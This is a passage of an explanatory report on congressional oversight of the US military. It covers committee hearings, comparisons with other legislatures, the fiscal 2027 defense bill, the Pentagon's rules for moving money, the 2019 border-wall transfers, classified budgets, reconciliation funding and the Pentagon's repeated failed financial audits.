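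Democratic and Republican majorities on the House committee called officers at about the same rate. The researchers had picked that committee because they thought growing partisanship would show up there first, for example if a majority hostile to the president called more generals in the hope that they would contradict him. If anything, officers made up a larger share of witnesses when one party held both the House and the White House, though some of those years were also the first years of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

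The stable shares suggest that Congress has not replaced civilian officials with generals as witnesses, but they are little evidence of how searching the questions were. The number of witnesses fell by more than a third between 1985–86 and 2015–16, which is consistent with Fowler's finding for the Senate. But the 1975–76 figure was also fairly low, so the mid-1980s may have been an unusual peak.

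In September 2021, after US troops had left Afghanistan, the House Armed Services Committee held a hearing on the withdrawal. Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the committee, called it to examine a Democratic president's decision. Republicans asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the regional commander what they had advised, and both confirmed that they had wanted to keep about 2,500 troops in the country. Both also praised the way the White House had weighed their advice. Smith had objected in advance to these questions because officers cannot advise a president freely if they expect to repeat the advice in public. His objection was reasonable, but Congress would learn much less about wars if it never asked officers what they had advised.

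### What other legislatures lack

Few other legislatures could have held that hearing. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald compared the legislatures of 15 democracies, relying largely on interviews, and judged each by its access to information, its willingness to oversee and its power to use what it learned. Only Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, matched Congress. Many defense committees could not see classified material or compel witnesses, and most had very small staffs. Members of Chile's congress were still trying to find out how much the military spent. When the researchers asked officers whether they thought about the legislature when making decisions, most said no or not much.

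Saideman and colleagues found that the number and focus of committees, and the government's control over them, mattered more to oversight than whether a country had a presidential or parliamentary system. They had expected the type of government to explain the differences, but Brazil and Chile have presidents and weak oversight, while Britain and Canada are both parliamentary and differ a good deal. In Canada, party discipline usually keeps government members of a committee from embarrassing ministers. In Britain, members are more willing to defy their leaders, and in Australia the government often lacks a majority in the upper house.

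The opposition may not want better access either. In a study of Canada, Lagassé and Saideman argue that opposition parties gain more votes as public critics of the government than as well-informed monitors who must keep secrets. A member who accepts a classified briefing can no longer criticize the government freely on that subject. So giving legislators security clearances, as Saideman and colleagues recommend, might improve oversight less than they hope where parties compete mainly for headlines.

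Beyond access, the Bundestag has influence over individual items in the defense budget, and its parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces reports to its defense committee. Germany's constitution also gives that committee the powers of a committee of inquiry, and the committee must investigate a matter if a quarter of its members demand it. Opposition parties used this right in 2019 to examine the defense ministry's contracts with outside consultants while Ursula von der Leyen was minister. The inquiry did little to hold her to account because she left to lead the European Commission before it finished, but it did force the governing parties to go through an investigation they had not wanted.

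### The fiscal 2027 bill

A congressional minority in the United States has no such right, but the defense bill for fiscal 2027 shows what it can do instead. The House committee approved the bill 44–12 on June 4, 2026, and the Senate committee approved its own version 18–9 on June 12, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Each version would authorize $1.15 trillion. By then the country had been at war with Iran for more than three months, and the bill lost its bipartisan support on the floor.

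On July 14, Senate Republicans failed to open debate on the fiscal 2027 bill, winning the vote 50–46 but needing 60, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA FY 2027 Negotiations Delayed Due to Continued Disputes*. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the war and to the size of the bill. The House passed its version 216–212 on July 22, with six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans against (House Republican Cloakroom, 2026). The previous December, 115 Democrats had backed the compromise bill for fiscal 2026, which passed 312–112 (Roll Call, 2025). Conservative amendments also turned some Democrats against the new bill, according to E&E News' *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*.

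In September, committee staff began reconciling the House bill with the Senate committee's version, which the full Senate had never debated. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists the total amount and the war among the main disputes. Neither version restricts the war. Both would rename the Department of Defense the Department of War, which still requires a final law.

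Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reported that an amendment by Senator Tammy Duckworth to limit the war had failed along party lines. Democrats revived the idea in December as a condition for a stopgap spending bill. On December 3, the Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward passing that bill and the NDAA as one package. He said the NDAA had come together well enough to pass, but negotiators had not settled the limits on the war (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Adam Smith, now the House committee's senior Democrat, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise.

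### Does oversight depend on who holds Congress?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027. They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts. In preparation, Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information and to work with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

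The events of 2026 support the view that oversight depends heavily on party control. Senate Democrats could block the defense bill, but as a minority they could not issue a subpoena or call a hearing on the war. Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) reported that House Republicans blocked an effort to impeach Hegseth. Saideman and colleagues think American oversight increasingly depends on which party runs each chamber. General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, has said that senators treat military leaders more gently when their own party holds the White House.

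There are many exceptions. Truman, Goldwater, Warner and Smith all challenged administrations of their own party, and a Republican Congress withheld Hegseth's travel money. Gillibrand's chief Senate opponent on prosecutions was a fellow Democrat. But most of these disputes were about waste, contracts or military organization, where a member could disagree with the Pentagon without attacking the president. Smith's hearing was about a presidential decision, but it came only after the withdrawal had become a public disaster. A committee run by the president's party is least likely to investigate a war he is still fighting, though William Fulbright, a Democrat, held televised hearings on Vietnam in 1966 while Lyndon Johnson was escalating the war. Fowler's findings suggest that such investigations have become rarer.

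A sudden increase in hearings in 2027 would fit the partisan explanation, so it would not show that Congress had become willing again to do oversight. A better test would be whether the same committee chairs kept holding hearings under a Democratic president.

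## Control of military spending

Control of money is a legislature's strongest power over its armed forces, because refusing money takes few votes. If an American president vetoes a law that restricts him, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, but either chamber can withhold money by not passing a spending bill. The Constitution forbids the government to spend what Congress has not appropriated and limits army appropriations to two years, so every administration has to keep asking Congress for more.

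Congress used its control of spending to end the bombing of Cambodia, which had continued openly after the secret raids. In June 1973 President Nixon vetoed a spending bill that cut off funds for the bombing, and the House failed to override him. But much of the government was about to run out of money, and members threatened to attach the ban to other bills he needed. Nixon accepted a ban on combat throughout Indochina from August 15, and the bombing stopped that day.

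Congress's threat to withhold funding is less useful in ordinary disputes. Refusing to fund the whole Pentagon also cuts off soldiers' pay, and the Pentagon has reserves. When the government shut down on October 1, 2025, the department still had $382.4 billion from earlier years that it had not committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). The administration paid the troops that month with about $8 billion that Congress had granted for research. Congress therefore exercises most of its control over spending through individual programs.

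### From request to spending line

Suppose the Air Force wants $100 million for missiles in fiscal 2026. The request goes through the Pentagon's budget review and reaches Congress in the president's budget. The annual defense law can authorize the missiles, but only an appropriations act supplies the money. The House and Senate defense appropriations subcommittees question officials about the request and decide how much to grant.

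The act usually gives a single sum for a whole account, such as all Air Force missile purchases, while the $100 million appears as one line in the tables of an explanatory statement published with the act. After the president signs the act, the White House budget office releases the money to the Pentagon, usually in installments. The Air Force then signs a contract, which commits the money, and the Treasury pays the manufacturer as the work proceeds.

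The fiscal 2026 cycle was much less orderly. The administration released its request in stages, finishing in late June 2025. One member complained on the House floor that the committee had written its bill without the full request, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Congress finished the appropriations act on February 3, 2026, after two lapses in funding and a stopgap law. The stopgap let existing work continue but barred the Pentagon from using fiscal 2026 money to start research programs or speed up production, so the Air Force would have had to wait four months for the $100 million to build its missiles faster if it had wanted it then.

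### What the Pentagon may move

Needs change during the year, so Congress lets the Pentagon move some of its appropriated money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) explains that a move within an account is a reprogramming and a move between accounts is a transfer, but the Pentagon calls both "reprogramming actions".

The current thresholds are in the explanatory statement to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. The Pentagon needs approval to move more than $15 million, or more than 20 percent of a procurement or research line if that is less. The limit is $15 million for the $100 million missile line and would be $10 million for a $50 million line. The limits apply to the total moved over the year, so the Pentagon cannot avoid them by moving $14 million twice.

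Size is only one of the triggers. A 2026 request form, the Pentagon's *RC Personnel*, lists three others: using transfer authority, touching an item of special interest to Congress, and starting something new. For the missile line, the rules work roughly like this:

| Proposed use of the missile money | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| $10 million for an existing program in the same account | Move it, then report it |
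| $16 million for an existing program in the same account | Get approval first |
| Any amount for another account, such as fuel | Get approval first |
| Any amount for a new program | Get approval first |
| Any amount for something Congress refused to fund | Nothing; the law forbids the transfer |
| Urgent equipment to prevent combat deaths | Notify the committees within 15 days of the decision |

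The exception in the last row comes from *Execution Flexibilities for the Department of Defense Appropriations*, a Pentagon guide to the fiscal 2025 rules. Those rules limited such purchases to $200 million a year. Some other moves also require only notice. For example, the Pentagon must tell the committees 30 days before it shifts more than $15 million between certain parts of the special operations budget.

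The leaders of the four defense committees review reprogramming actions that need approval, and any one committee can refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities* counts 2,233 published reprogramming actions between fiscal 1999 and 2019, or more than 100 a year, though not all of them needed approval.

### Law and custom

Much of this system has no basis in law. The U.S. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), in the text the House sent to the Senate that January, allows the secretary of defense to transfer up to $6 billion with the White House budget office's consent. The money must go to a higher-priority item that meets an unforeseen military requirement and that Congress has not denied. The secretary must notify Congress promptly, but the provision does not require any committee to agree.

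The Pentagon guide acknowledges that the law requires only prompt notice, and that the department asks for approval because it has "an understanding" with the committees. Congress would struggle to make the understanding binding, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot reserve a power to veto executive decisions without passing a new law. The same reasoning applies to a committee.

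The committees can still punish the Pentagon for ignoring them, because Congress sets a cap each year on how much money the department can transfer. If the Pentagon overrides the committees one year, Congress may set a sharply lower cap the next. The cap was $4 billion in fiscal 2021 and $8 billion in fiscal 2025.

In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress gave legal force to one part of the system, the tables that list its changes to the Pentagon's request. If the appropriators had added $20 million to the missile line, the Air Force could not use the general transfer power to spend that money on something else.

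### The border wall

The understanding broke down in 2019. President Trump had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day partial shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion. He signed the bill on February 15 and declared a national emergency the same day to take more money from other sources, mainly the Pentagon.

One of the administration's two legal routes was a law that lets the Pentagon help other agencies by building fences across drug-smuggling corridors. The Pentagon's counterdrug account held far too little for this, so in March acting secretary Patrick Shanahan used the general transfer power to move $1 billion into it from Army personnel accounts. He moved another $1.5 billion in May. In February 2020 his successor, Mark Esper, added $3.8 billion, taking much of it from aircraft, ships and National Guard equipment that Congress had chosen to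 fund.

The other route was section 2808, a law that lets the secretary carry out military construction during a national emergency without Congress's authorization. In September 2019, Esper used it to take $3.6 billion from 127 construction projects, many of them on US bases. Together the two routes provided $9.9 billion, about seven times what Congress had granted in February 2019.

Adam Smith, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and Peter Visclosky, who chaired the House defense appropriations panel, refused the March transfer in writing, but the Pentagon went ahead. Shanahan told Smith's committee that he understood the department might lose its transfer privileges as a result. The Congressional Research Service later found that the counterdrug transfers met the Pentagon's own criteria for requiring prior approval. The comptroller had filed them simply as a "reprogramming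 action", a category the department had not used for completed transfers since at least fiscal 1999.

Several states, the Sierra Club and a coalition of border communities sued, arguing that the wall was not an unforeseen military requirement and that Congress had already denied the money. A federal judge in California blocked the counterdrug transfers in May 2019. That July, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the spending continue while the case proceeded, because the government had made a sufficient showing that the challengers had no right to sue over the transfer law. An appeals court ruled in June 2020 that the transfers were unlawful, but the Supreme Court again refused to stop construction.

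The House of Representatives also sued, and an appeals court in Washington ruled in September 2020 that the House could bring a case over spending without an appropriation. President Biden then ended the emergency and stopped the construction, and in 2021 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court rulings because circumstances had changed. The Supreme Court never decided whether the transfers were legal. By then the Pentagon had spent or committed most of the money.

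Congress did less than Shanahan had feared. It voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed both resolutions, and supporters in each chamber fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. House appropriators proposed a much lower transfer cap for fiscal 2020, but the final law kept it at $4 billion. The committees did lower the threshold for procurement moves from $20 million to $10 million, and have since raised it to $15 million.

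The defense law for fiscal 2021 made the clearest change by limiting emergency construction under section 2808 to $500 million in total and $100 million inside the United States. Those limits would rule out another $3.6 billion transfer of that kind, but they do not cover the counterdrug route, which supplied the larger share of the wall money. The newer protection for money that Congress has added to procurement and research lines would block some of the transfers Esper made in 2020, but an administration could still take money from other lines.

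The committees' restraint is understandable, because a very low cap would also stop transfers they want. But it lets an administration willing to annoy them for a year or two get a lot of money for a project Congress has rejected.

### Secret budgets

Committees can see the budget lines they control, but some are hidden from the public. A classified annex to the explanatory statement lists the amounts for secret programs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the annex covers the CIA, the National Security Agency and military intelligence, and its amounts are included in the totals of ordinary Pentagon accounts. Adding up the public lines therefore gives the correct total for the Pentagon but does not show how much of it goes to the CIA.

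The Pentagon also moves secret money during the year. A form from fiscal 2026 records a transfer and realignment of $111.5 million, with an increase in an Air Force research line called "Classified Programs". The move includes a new start, but the explanation is secret. In July, the Pentagon (2026) used a similar form to move $23.8 million and confirmed that this changed the purpose for which Congress had granted it. The public can learn from these forms that money moved and roughly where it went, but cannot judge whether the move was justified.

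The government publishes two totals for intelligence spending. A 2007 law requires it to disclose the total for the national intelligence program, and the Pentagon discloses one for military intelligence. For fiscal 2024 they were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion. The totals show whether intelligence spending is growing, but neither includes every secret weapons program.

William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, sued to obtain the CIA's accounts. A 1949 law lets the agency's director account for certain spending with only a signed certificate. Richardson argued that this violated the Constitution, which requires the government to publish a regular "Statement and Account" of all public money. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he could not sue, because the secrecy affected him no differently from any other taxpayer. Chief Justice Warren Burger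 accepted that this might mean nobody could sue. He thought this suggested that the Constitution had left the matter to Congress and the voters.

Burger's answer works better for Congress than for voters, who can hardly punish a representative for approving spending they have never heard of. Oversight of these budget lines depends almost entirely on the few legislators and staff whom the government gives access to the programs.

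### Money outside the annual bills

Since 2025, a large share of defense money has come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, without the minority votes an ordinary bill usually needs. In July 2025, Republicans used it to provide $156.2 billion for defense, of which $152.3 billion went to the Pentagon. The armed services committees wrote the defense provisions, and the Pentagon has until the end of fiscal 2029 to commit the money.

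Appropriators found the military money in the reconciliation law hard to track. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon presented $113.3 billion of it as part of its fiscal 2026 request, although Congress had already enacted it as fiscal 2025 money. The Pentagon's annual request also did not match what the law funded. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the department found $26.6 billion in shortfalls as a result and asked the appropriators to cover them.

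The clearest example of appropriators losing control is Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system for the United States. The Pentagon did not give them complete budget details, including a final design and measures of cost and schedule, for $23 billion in reconciliation money. The appropriators wrote that they could not oversee the year's planned projects effectively and told the secretary to send a spending plan within 60 days. If the $23 billion had been annual money, they could have withheld it until they received the plan.

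For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $350 billion through reconciliation, on top of about $1.1 trillion in annual funding. According to MeriTalk, the $350 billion included $113.1 billion to expand the defense industry, $53.6 billion for drone production and $17.1 billion for Golden Dome. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reported that House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". In June 2026, Defense Daily's *McConnell* reported that two senior Republican appropriators in the Senate opposed another reconciliation bill.

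On November 16, Senate appropriators released a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion reconciliation request into annual funding, mostly for multiyear munitions contracts. To make room, they cut shipbuilding and research, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. The bill would raise annual funding for Golden Dome from the $400 million the administration requested to $9.4 billion.

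The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money is a poor way to pay for long contracts, because manufacturers will not build factories without steady orders. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee has an interest in criticizing reconciliation, which takes decisions away from appropriators, but the slow spending does weaken the argument that reconciliation is faster.

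The Senate bill was still a committee proposal. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced when it would debate the bill. Even if the bill passes, about four-fifths of the $350 billion will remain outside the annual process. On January 3, Republicans will lose the majorities they need to pass another reconciliation bill, so the administration will probably have to seek much of that money from a Democratic Congress or do without it.

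### Paying for the Iran war

The Trump administration began the war with Iran in 2026 without first asking Congress for money to fight it. On June 29, the Pentagon asked congressional committees to let it move about $4.3 billion of its fiscal 2026 money, mainly to cover higher personnel and operating costs.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to shift $4.3B to pay for increasing operation and personnel* (2026) describes a 47-page list that would send $1.1 billion each to Army and Army National Guard personnel. The Pentagon proposed to take $612 million from surveillance ships whose construction was running late and $191 million from the F-35 fighter. The reprogramming list gave the committees plenty of detail about individual programs but did not specify how much of the need came from the war.

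On June 23, the Senate voted 50–48 for a resolution to block military action against Iran. The House had already passed the resolution, which was largely symbolic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon seeks $80 billion from Congress for Iran war* (2026). The next day, the administration formally asked Congress for extra money. Members who opposed the war then had to decide whether to fund it, knowing that a refusal could leave the forces short of pay, fuel and munitions.

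The White House's supplemental budget request for fiscal 2026 included $67.1 billion for defense. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists $21 billion for munitions, $17.3 billion for operations, $12.1 billion for "Other Classified Programs" and $1.2 billion for "Administration priorities". According to the report, the White House gave too little detail to show whether any of the items were also in the fiscal 2027 request. Several House appropriators reportedly asked for more detail at a closed hearing on July 1.

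Much of the money was for things other than running the war. In the Pentagon's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026), Secretary Hegseth put $21.3 billion under readiness and $45.9 billion under "accelerating critical capabilities", which included satellites and computing as well as replacement munitions. That week he estimated that the war had cost $37.5 billion (Turan, *US House approves $95B Republican budget plan for Iran war*, 2026). An urgent request gives officials a good opportunity to ask for items that might have been hard to get approved in the regular budget, and committees have less time to find them.

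On July 22, the House voted 216–214 for a $95 billion budget plan that would fund the war through reconciliation, along with farm aid and parts of Trump's election legislation, Turan reported. Reconciliation would let Republicans pay for the war without Democratic votes, but the plan still needed Senate approval, and some Republicans there had doubts about both the war money and the election provisions.

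### The Pentagon's case for flexibility

Pentagon officials have good reasons to want fewer controls. They begin planning a budget more than two years before they can spend it, and technology and threats change in the meantime. "Our adversaries do not follow our multi-year budget cycle", Hegseth told Senate appropriators in July. The Pentagon's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform and Other Budget Execution Flexibilities* (2025) likewise argues that the department needs to respond faster to urgent needs and adopt new technology as it appears. Late appropriations, which are largely the fault of Congress and the White House, add to the problem.

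The approval thresholds are also very low for a department this size. A threshold of $15 million is less than 0.002 percent of the fiscal 2026 appropriation. A program manager who finds a better drone may need approval from four committees to buy a few, and may decide it is easier to keep buying the old one.

A commission that Congress created to study the budget process agreed that the Pentagon needed more flexibility. It recommended letting the department reprogram between 0.1 and 1.5 percent of the funds in an account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). For the Army's $58.2 billion operating account, even 0.1 percent would be about $58 million, nearly four times the present threshold.

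Higher thresholds of this kind would reduce oversight only slightly, because the committees would still set each program's budget and could review the moves afterwards. The case is much weaker for Hegseth's request for another $6 billion in transfer authority, which would double the year's cap, and weaker still for $350 billion outside the annual bills. Managers do not need either one to switch drones quickly. The committees also have reason to be cautious because the administration justified the wall transfers under a provision Congress wrote for unforeseen military needs.

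## The Pentagon's failed audits

Congress decides what the Pentagon may spend. Financial auditors then check whether the department's accounts reliably show what it has spent, what it owns and what it owes. On November 16, 2026, the Pentagon failed this audit for the ninth year in a row. According to GAO, it is the only one of the 24 agencies covered by the main federal audit law that has never passed.

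### What the auditors test

Suppose the Army's books list 400 truck engines worth $20 million. The auditors pick some engines from the list and look for them in the warehouse to check that recorded items exist. Then they pick engines off the shelves and look for them in the books, because the accounts are also wrong if the Army owns engines it never recorded. They compare the recorded value with contracts and invoices, and check that the engines belong to the Army and not to a contractor. To check spending, they choose ledger entries and ask for the order, delivery receipt and proof of payment for each.

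If the samples contain few errors, the auditors can reasonably trust the rest of the books. A clean opinion means that any remaining errors are too small to mislead a reader. A qualified opinion means that the accounts are sound except in areas the auditors name, and an adverse opinion means that they are seriously wrong. The Pentagon has received a disclaimer every year. DoW OIG (2026), the office of the department's inspector general, said the department received the eighth because it could not provide enough reliable evidence that its statements were fair.

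The audits don't test whether the department spent its money well. The Boeing tanker lease that John Warner's committee refused was a bad deal, but it could have passed an audit if it had been properly documented.

### Unaudited money and missing money

After the ninth failed audit, clean opinions did not cover $2 trillion of the department's $4.8 trillion in assets. Truthdig's *Pentagon Fails 9th Straight Audit, Can’t Account for $2 Trillion* repeated the common mistake of describing that amount as unaccounted for. Much of it consists of ships, aircraft, buildings and supplies bought over decades, or money still at the Treasury. The Navy still has a destroyer even if it has lost the documents that show what the ship cost.

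A much larger figure, $21 trillion, spread in 2018 after a researcher added up years of bookkeeping adjustments that lacked supporting documents. That was more than Congress had ever given the military. The total could grow so large because staff often adjust the same sum several times as it passes from one ledger to another.

But a disclaimer does not rule out theft at the Pentagon either. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* reported $10.8 billion in confirmed fraud for fiscal 2017 to 2024, which includes only the cases that investigators found and proved. Poor records make fraud easier to hide. GAO's *Financial Management* (1993) described an Air Force accountant who diverted about $2 million to his own bank accounts over three years.

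### From 1990 to the ninth failure

The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 introduced audited financial statements across the government. Stone's *Pentagon says it fails eighth audit, targets 2028 to pass* notes that the Pentagon was the last department to start full audits. For years the inspector general issued disclaimers after little testing, because the department admitted that its books were not ready. A plan to prepare them began in 2005, and in 2009 the comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, narrowed it to budget data and the most important equipment. Congress then ordered the department to be ready for a full audit by September 2017.

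The Pentagon's first full audit covered fiscal 2018. Patrick Shanahan, then the deputy secretary, told reporters, "We failed the audit, but we never expected to pass it." The sixth audit needed about 1,600 auditors and 700 site visits and cost $187 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for sixth straight year*.

Auditors also examine many of the department's components separately. When the Pentagon announced the results in November 2023, seven of 29 components had clean opinions and three opinions were pending. A year later, nine of 28 had clean opinions and three were again pending, Fox News reported. Michael McCord, the comptroller at the time, objected to the word "failed" and compared the results to a report card that was half good. But the department as a whole can get a clean opinion only if all of its large components have sound accounts.

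News reports differ on how many Pentagon components passed the 2026 audit. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* reports that Jules Hurst, the current comptroller, told Reuters that 14 of 25 had passed, up from 11, and that those 14 held 56 percent of the assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, citing Breaking Defense, gives the number as 12.

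The department's own announcement supports a count of 12 clean opinions. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), the announcement names only one new clean opinion, for a fund that pays for military retirees' health care, and acknowledges that the 56 percent includes opinions not due until early 2027. The department expected better opinions in February on four more components, two of them intelligence agencies. If all four are clean, the total will be 16, so Hurst's 14 matches neither the current count nor the forecast total.

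Measuring audit progress by share of assets also overstates the department's progress. Its retirement and health funds are very large and hold mainly Treasury securities, which are much easier to verify than spare parts. The armed services' main accounts, which cover most weapons and operations, are harder to audit.

### Why the records fail

The Pentagon has about 149 financial management systems, some of which run on 50-year-old code. The services built many of them for their own needs, long before anyone had to combine the results. One system may record a delivery, another the payment and a third the total, and they often use different descriptions for the same item. When the totals disagree, staff enter a correction by hand. An auditor who later asks for the documents behind the total may be unable to trace it past that correction.

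GAO found that the department had been trying to modernize its business and financial systems for more than 30 years and was spending billions of dollars a year on them. In the latest solution, officials work around the old systems by drawing data from 61 core systems into one platform, where auditors can take samples and artificial intelligence tools can match records. According to the Department of War, the platform received a clean opinion on its own controls in 2026. That should make the data easier to trace, but it does not prove the data were right when they entered the platform.

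Contractors largely manage the worldwide pool of F-35 fighter spare parts that the United States and its allies share. The Pentagon left its assets in the pool out of its financial statements. The auditors, quoted by Noury, reported that it could not supply reliable data on the assets' "existence, completeness or value". They also reported that the omission was a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to mislead readers of the statements.

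The Pentagon therefore depends on its contractors to tell it what it owns. GAO reported in 2023 that contractors had lost more than a million F-35 parts since 2018, worth over $85 million, and that the program office had reviewed less than 2 percent of those losses. The audit finding concerns a larger problem, which is that the department could not establish how much property it had.

### How the Marine Corps passed

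The Marine Corps is the only armed service with a clean opinion. The inspector general had earlier approved its budget accounts for fiscal 2012, but withdrew that opinion in 2015 after learning that some Marine Corps transactions were in Treasury accounts that the auditors had not tested.

For its next serious attempt, the Corps moved to a newer accounting system and had its auditors spend two years on a single audit. They visited more than 70 sites and checked about 7,800 buildings and other real property, 5,900 pieces of military equipment, 1.9 million spare parts and other supplies, and 24 million items of ammunition. Some of the ammunition was in Army and Navy depots, so the Corps also needed reliable records from other services. It received a clean opinion for fiscal 2023 and every year since, according to GAO.

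The auditors still found seven material weaknesses in the Marine Corps's internal checks, meaning failures severe enough to let a large error through. The Corps passed because enough people counted items and found documents, even though its routine checks remained unreliable. The larger services would find this harder to copy, because the Marine Corps is small and the Navy buys the Corps's aircraft.

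### The plan for 2028

Congress has given the Pentagon until December 31, 2028, to get a clean audit opinion for the whole department. In December 2025, Hurst wrote that the department would miss this goal "without a significant acceleration of its efforts", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails another audit, restates 2028 goal to finally pass* (2025). The inspector general's office found that 21 of 22 separate audits for fiscal 2025 showed no improvement, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027* reported.

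The new plan merges 25 sets of financial statements into eight. The department hopes for clean opinions in fiscal 2027 on the Navy's main account and on several funds that sell goods and services within the military. It hopes for a clean opinion in fiscal 2028 on a combined account for most of the remaining components. Starting in fiscal 2027, an outside accounting firm will do the department-wide audit under the inspector general's supervision.

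The auditors will also test far more individual transactions because they cannot rely on the Pentagon's internal checks. This could produce a clean opinion before the department replaces its old systems, but it might then have to repeat much of the work every year. The inspector general has warned of the extra cost and coordination.

Merging the statements reduces duplicated work, but it has drawbacks. Auditors judge errors against the size of the accounts, so a mistake that would keep a small agency from getting a clean opinion may hardly matter in a combined statement. The public will also get fewer opinions on individual agencies, and a count of clean opinions out of eight will not be comparable with earlier counts out of 25 or 29.

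The comptroller and the inspector general announced the changes together in the Department of War's *Coordinated Changes to DoW Financial Statement Presentation and DoW OIG Audit Approach* (2026). The two offices have to cooperate on access and timing, but the memo describes the new audit approach as support for a clean opinion by 2028, which is an awkward goal for an auditor to share with the organization it audits. The outside firm may help keep the audit independent if it is willing to issue a tenth or eleventh disclaimer of opinion.

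### A comptroller who cannot give orders

The plan also depends on the Army, Navy and Air Force doing what the comptroller asks. On November 30, 2026, GAO's *DOD Fiscal Management* concluded that the comptroller has no power to make them comply. The comptroller writes financial policy for the whole department, but the service secretaries report directly to the secretary of defense. GAO found no document that lets the comptroller enforce that policy. The body that was supposed to lead long-term financial reform has been inactive since September 2025.

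In March 2026 the Pentagon created a task force to lead the audit effort, and it can direct components to fix problems. Its leadership duties do not include fraud prevention, and GAO warned that the rush to pass the audit could push that work aside. The official who is supposed to help the comptroller's office lead fraud prevention has never done so. The department had a poor record on fraud even before the new plan. By May 2025 it had not carried out 13 of the 17 fraud recommendations GAO had made since 2019, according to GAO's *DOD Fraud Risk Management*.

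GAO made three recommendations in November. The Pentagon partly accepted two, on its oversight structure and on enforcement powers, and rejected the third, which was to plan for replacing key financial and antifraud staff when they leave. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* reports that the department wanted to handle succession across the whole organization rather than around one audit priority. The department also said it would update its fraud arrangements along with its audit strategy. GAO replied that these measures would still leave nobody with authority over the whole department.

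GAO has the better argument on enforcement. Secretary Hegseth can order the services to cooperate today, but a later secretary may care less about accounting, and the comptroller could then only try to persuade them.

### Accounts altered to protect secrets

Even with a clean opinion, the public could not fully rely on the details in the Pentagon's published accounts. In October 2018, weeks before the Pentagon announced its first audit results, the board that sets federal accounting rules adopted a standard that lets agencies change their published financial statements when the normal presentation would reveal classified information. An agency can move amounts from one line to another if its overall totals stay the same. It can also leave a component out of its own accounts and include it in another agency's. The board can permit further changes through interpretations that are themselves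 classified.

All agencies must print the same notice that the rules allow such changes, whether or not they have made any, so readers cannot tell which statements differ from the actual books. The board had a real problem to solve, because the Pentagon's accounts include hidden money for intelligence agencies, and without the standard an agency might have had to choose between revealing secrets and breaking accounting rules. But altered statements can now comply with those rules and receive a clean audit opinion. Only auditors with security clearances can check the statements against the original records.

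### Nine failures and no budget penalty

Repeated audit failures have not cost the Pentagon money. On December 18, 2025, Trump signed a defense policy law worth nearly $901 billion, and the department announced its eighth failed audit the next day. The administration then requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, a 44 percent increase by GAO's count. The Pahrump Valley Times editorial *Pentagon wants billions more, still can’t pass an audit* called for Congress to tie extra funding to financial reforms. Senators Bernie Sanders and Charles Grassley have proposed making components that fail give up a small share of their budgets, but Congress has not agreed.

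Automatic cuts would be a crude remedy because they could reduce maintenance or training before they affected the managers who keep bad records. They would also give officials another reason to press auditors for a favorable opinion.

The audits have also been useful, even without a penalty for failing. During the first one, the Navy found $81 million of usable aircraft parts in Jacksonville, Florida, that its inventory system had not tracked, and used some of them to fill urgent orders. Deccan Herald's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for the sixth straight year* reports that a later Navy review of $17 billion in old spending commitments freed $330 million. That is more than the $187 million cost of the sixth audit, though that figure excludes the cost of fixing the problems auditors find. GAO also credits the audits with savings, better systems and stronger cybersecurity, but it relies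 on the department's own account of these benefits.

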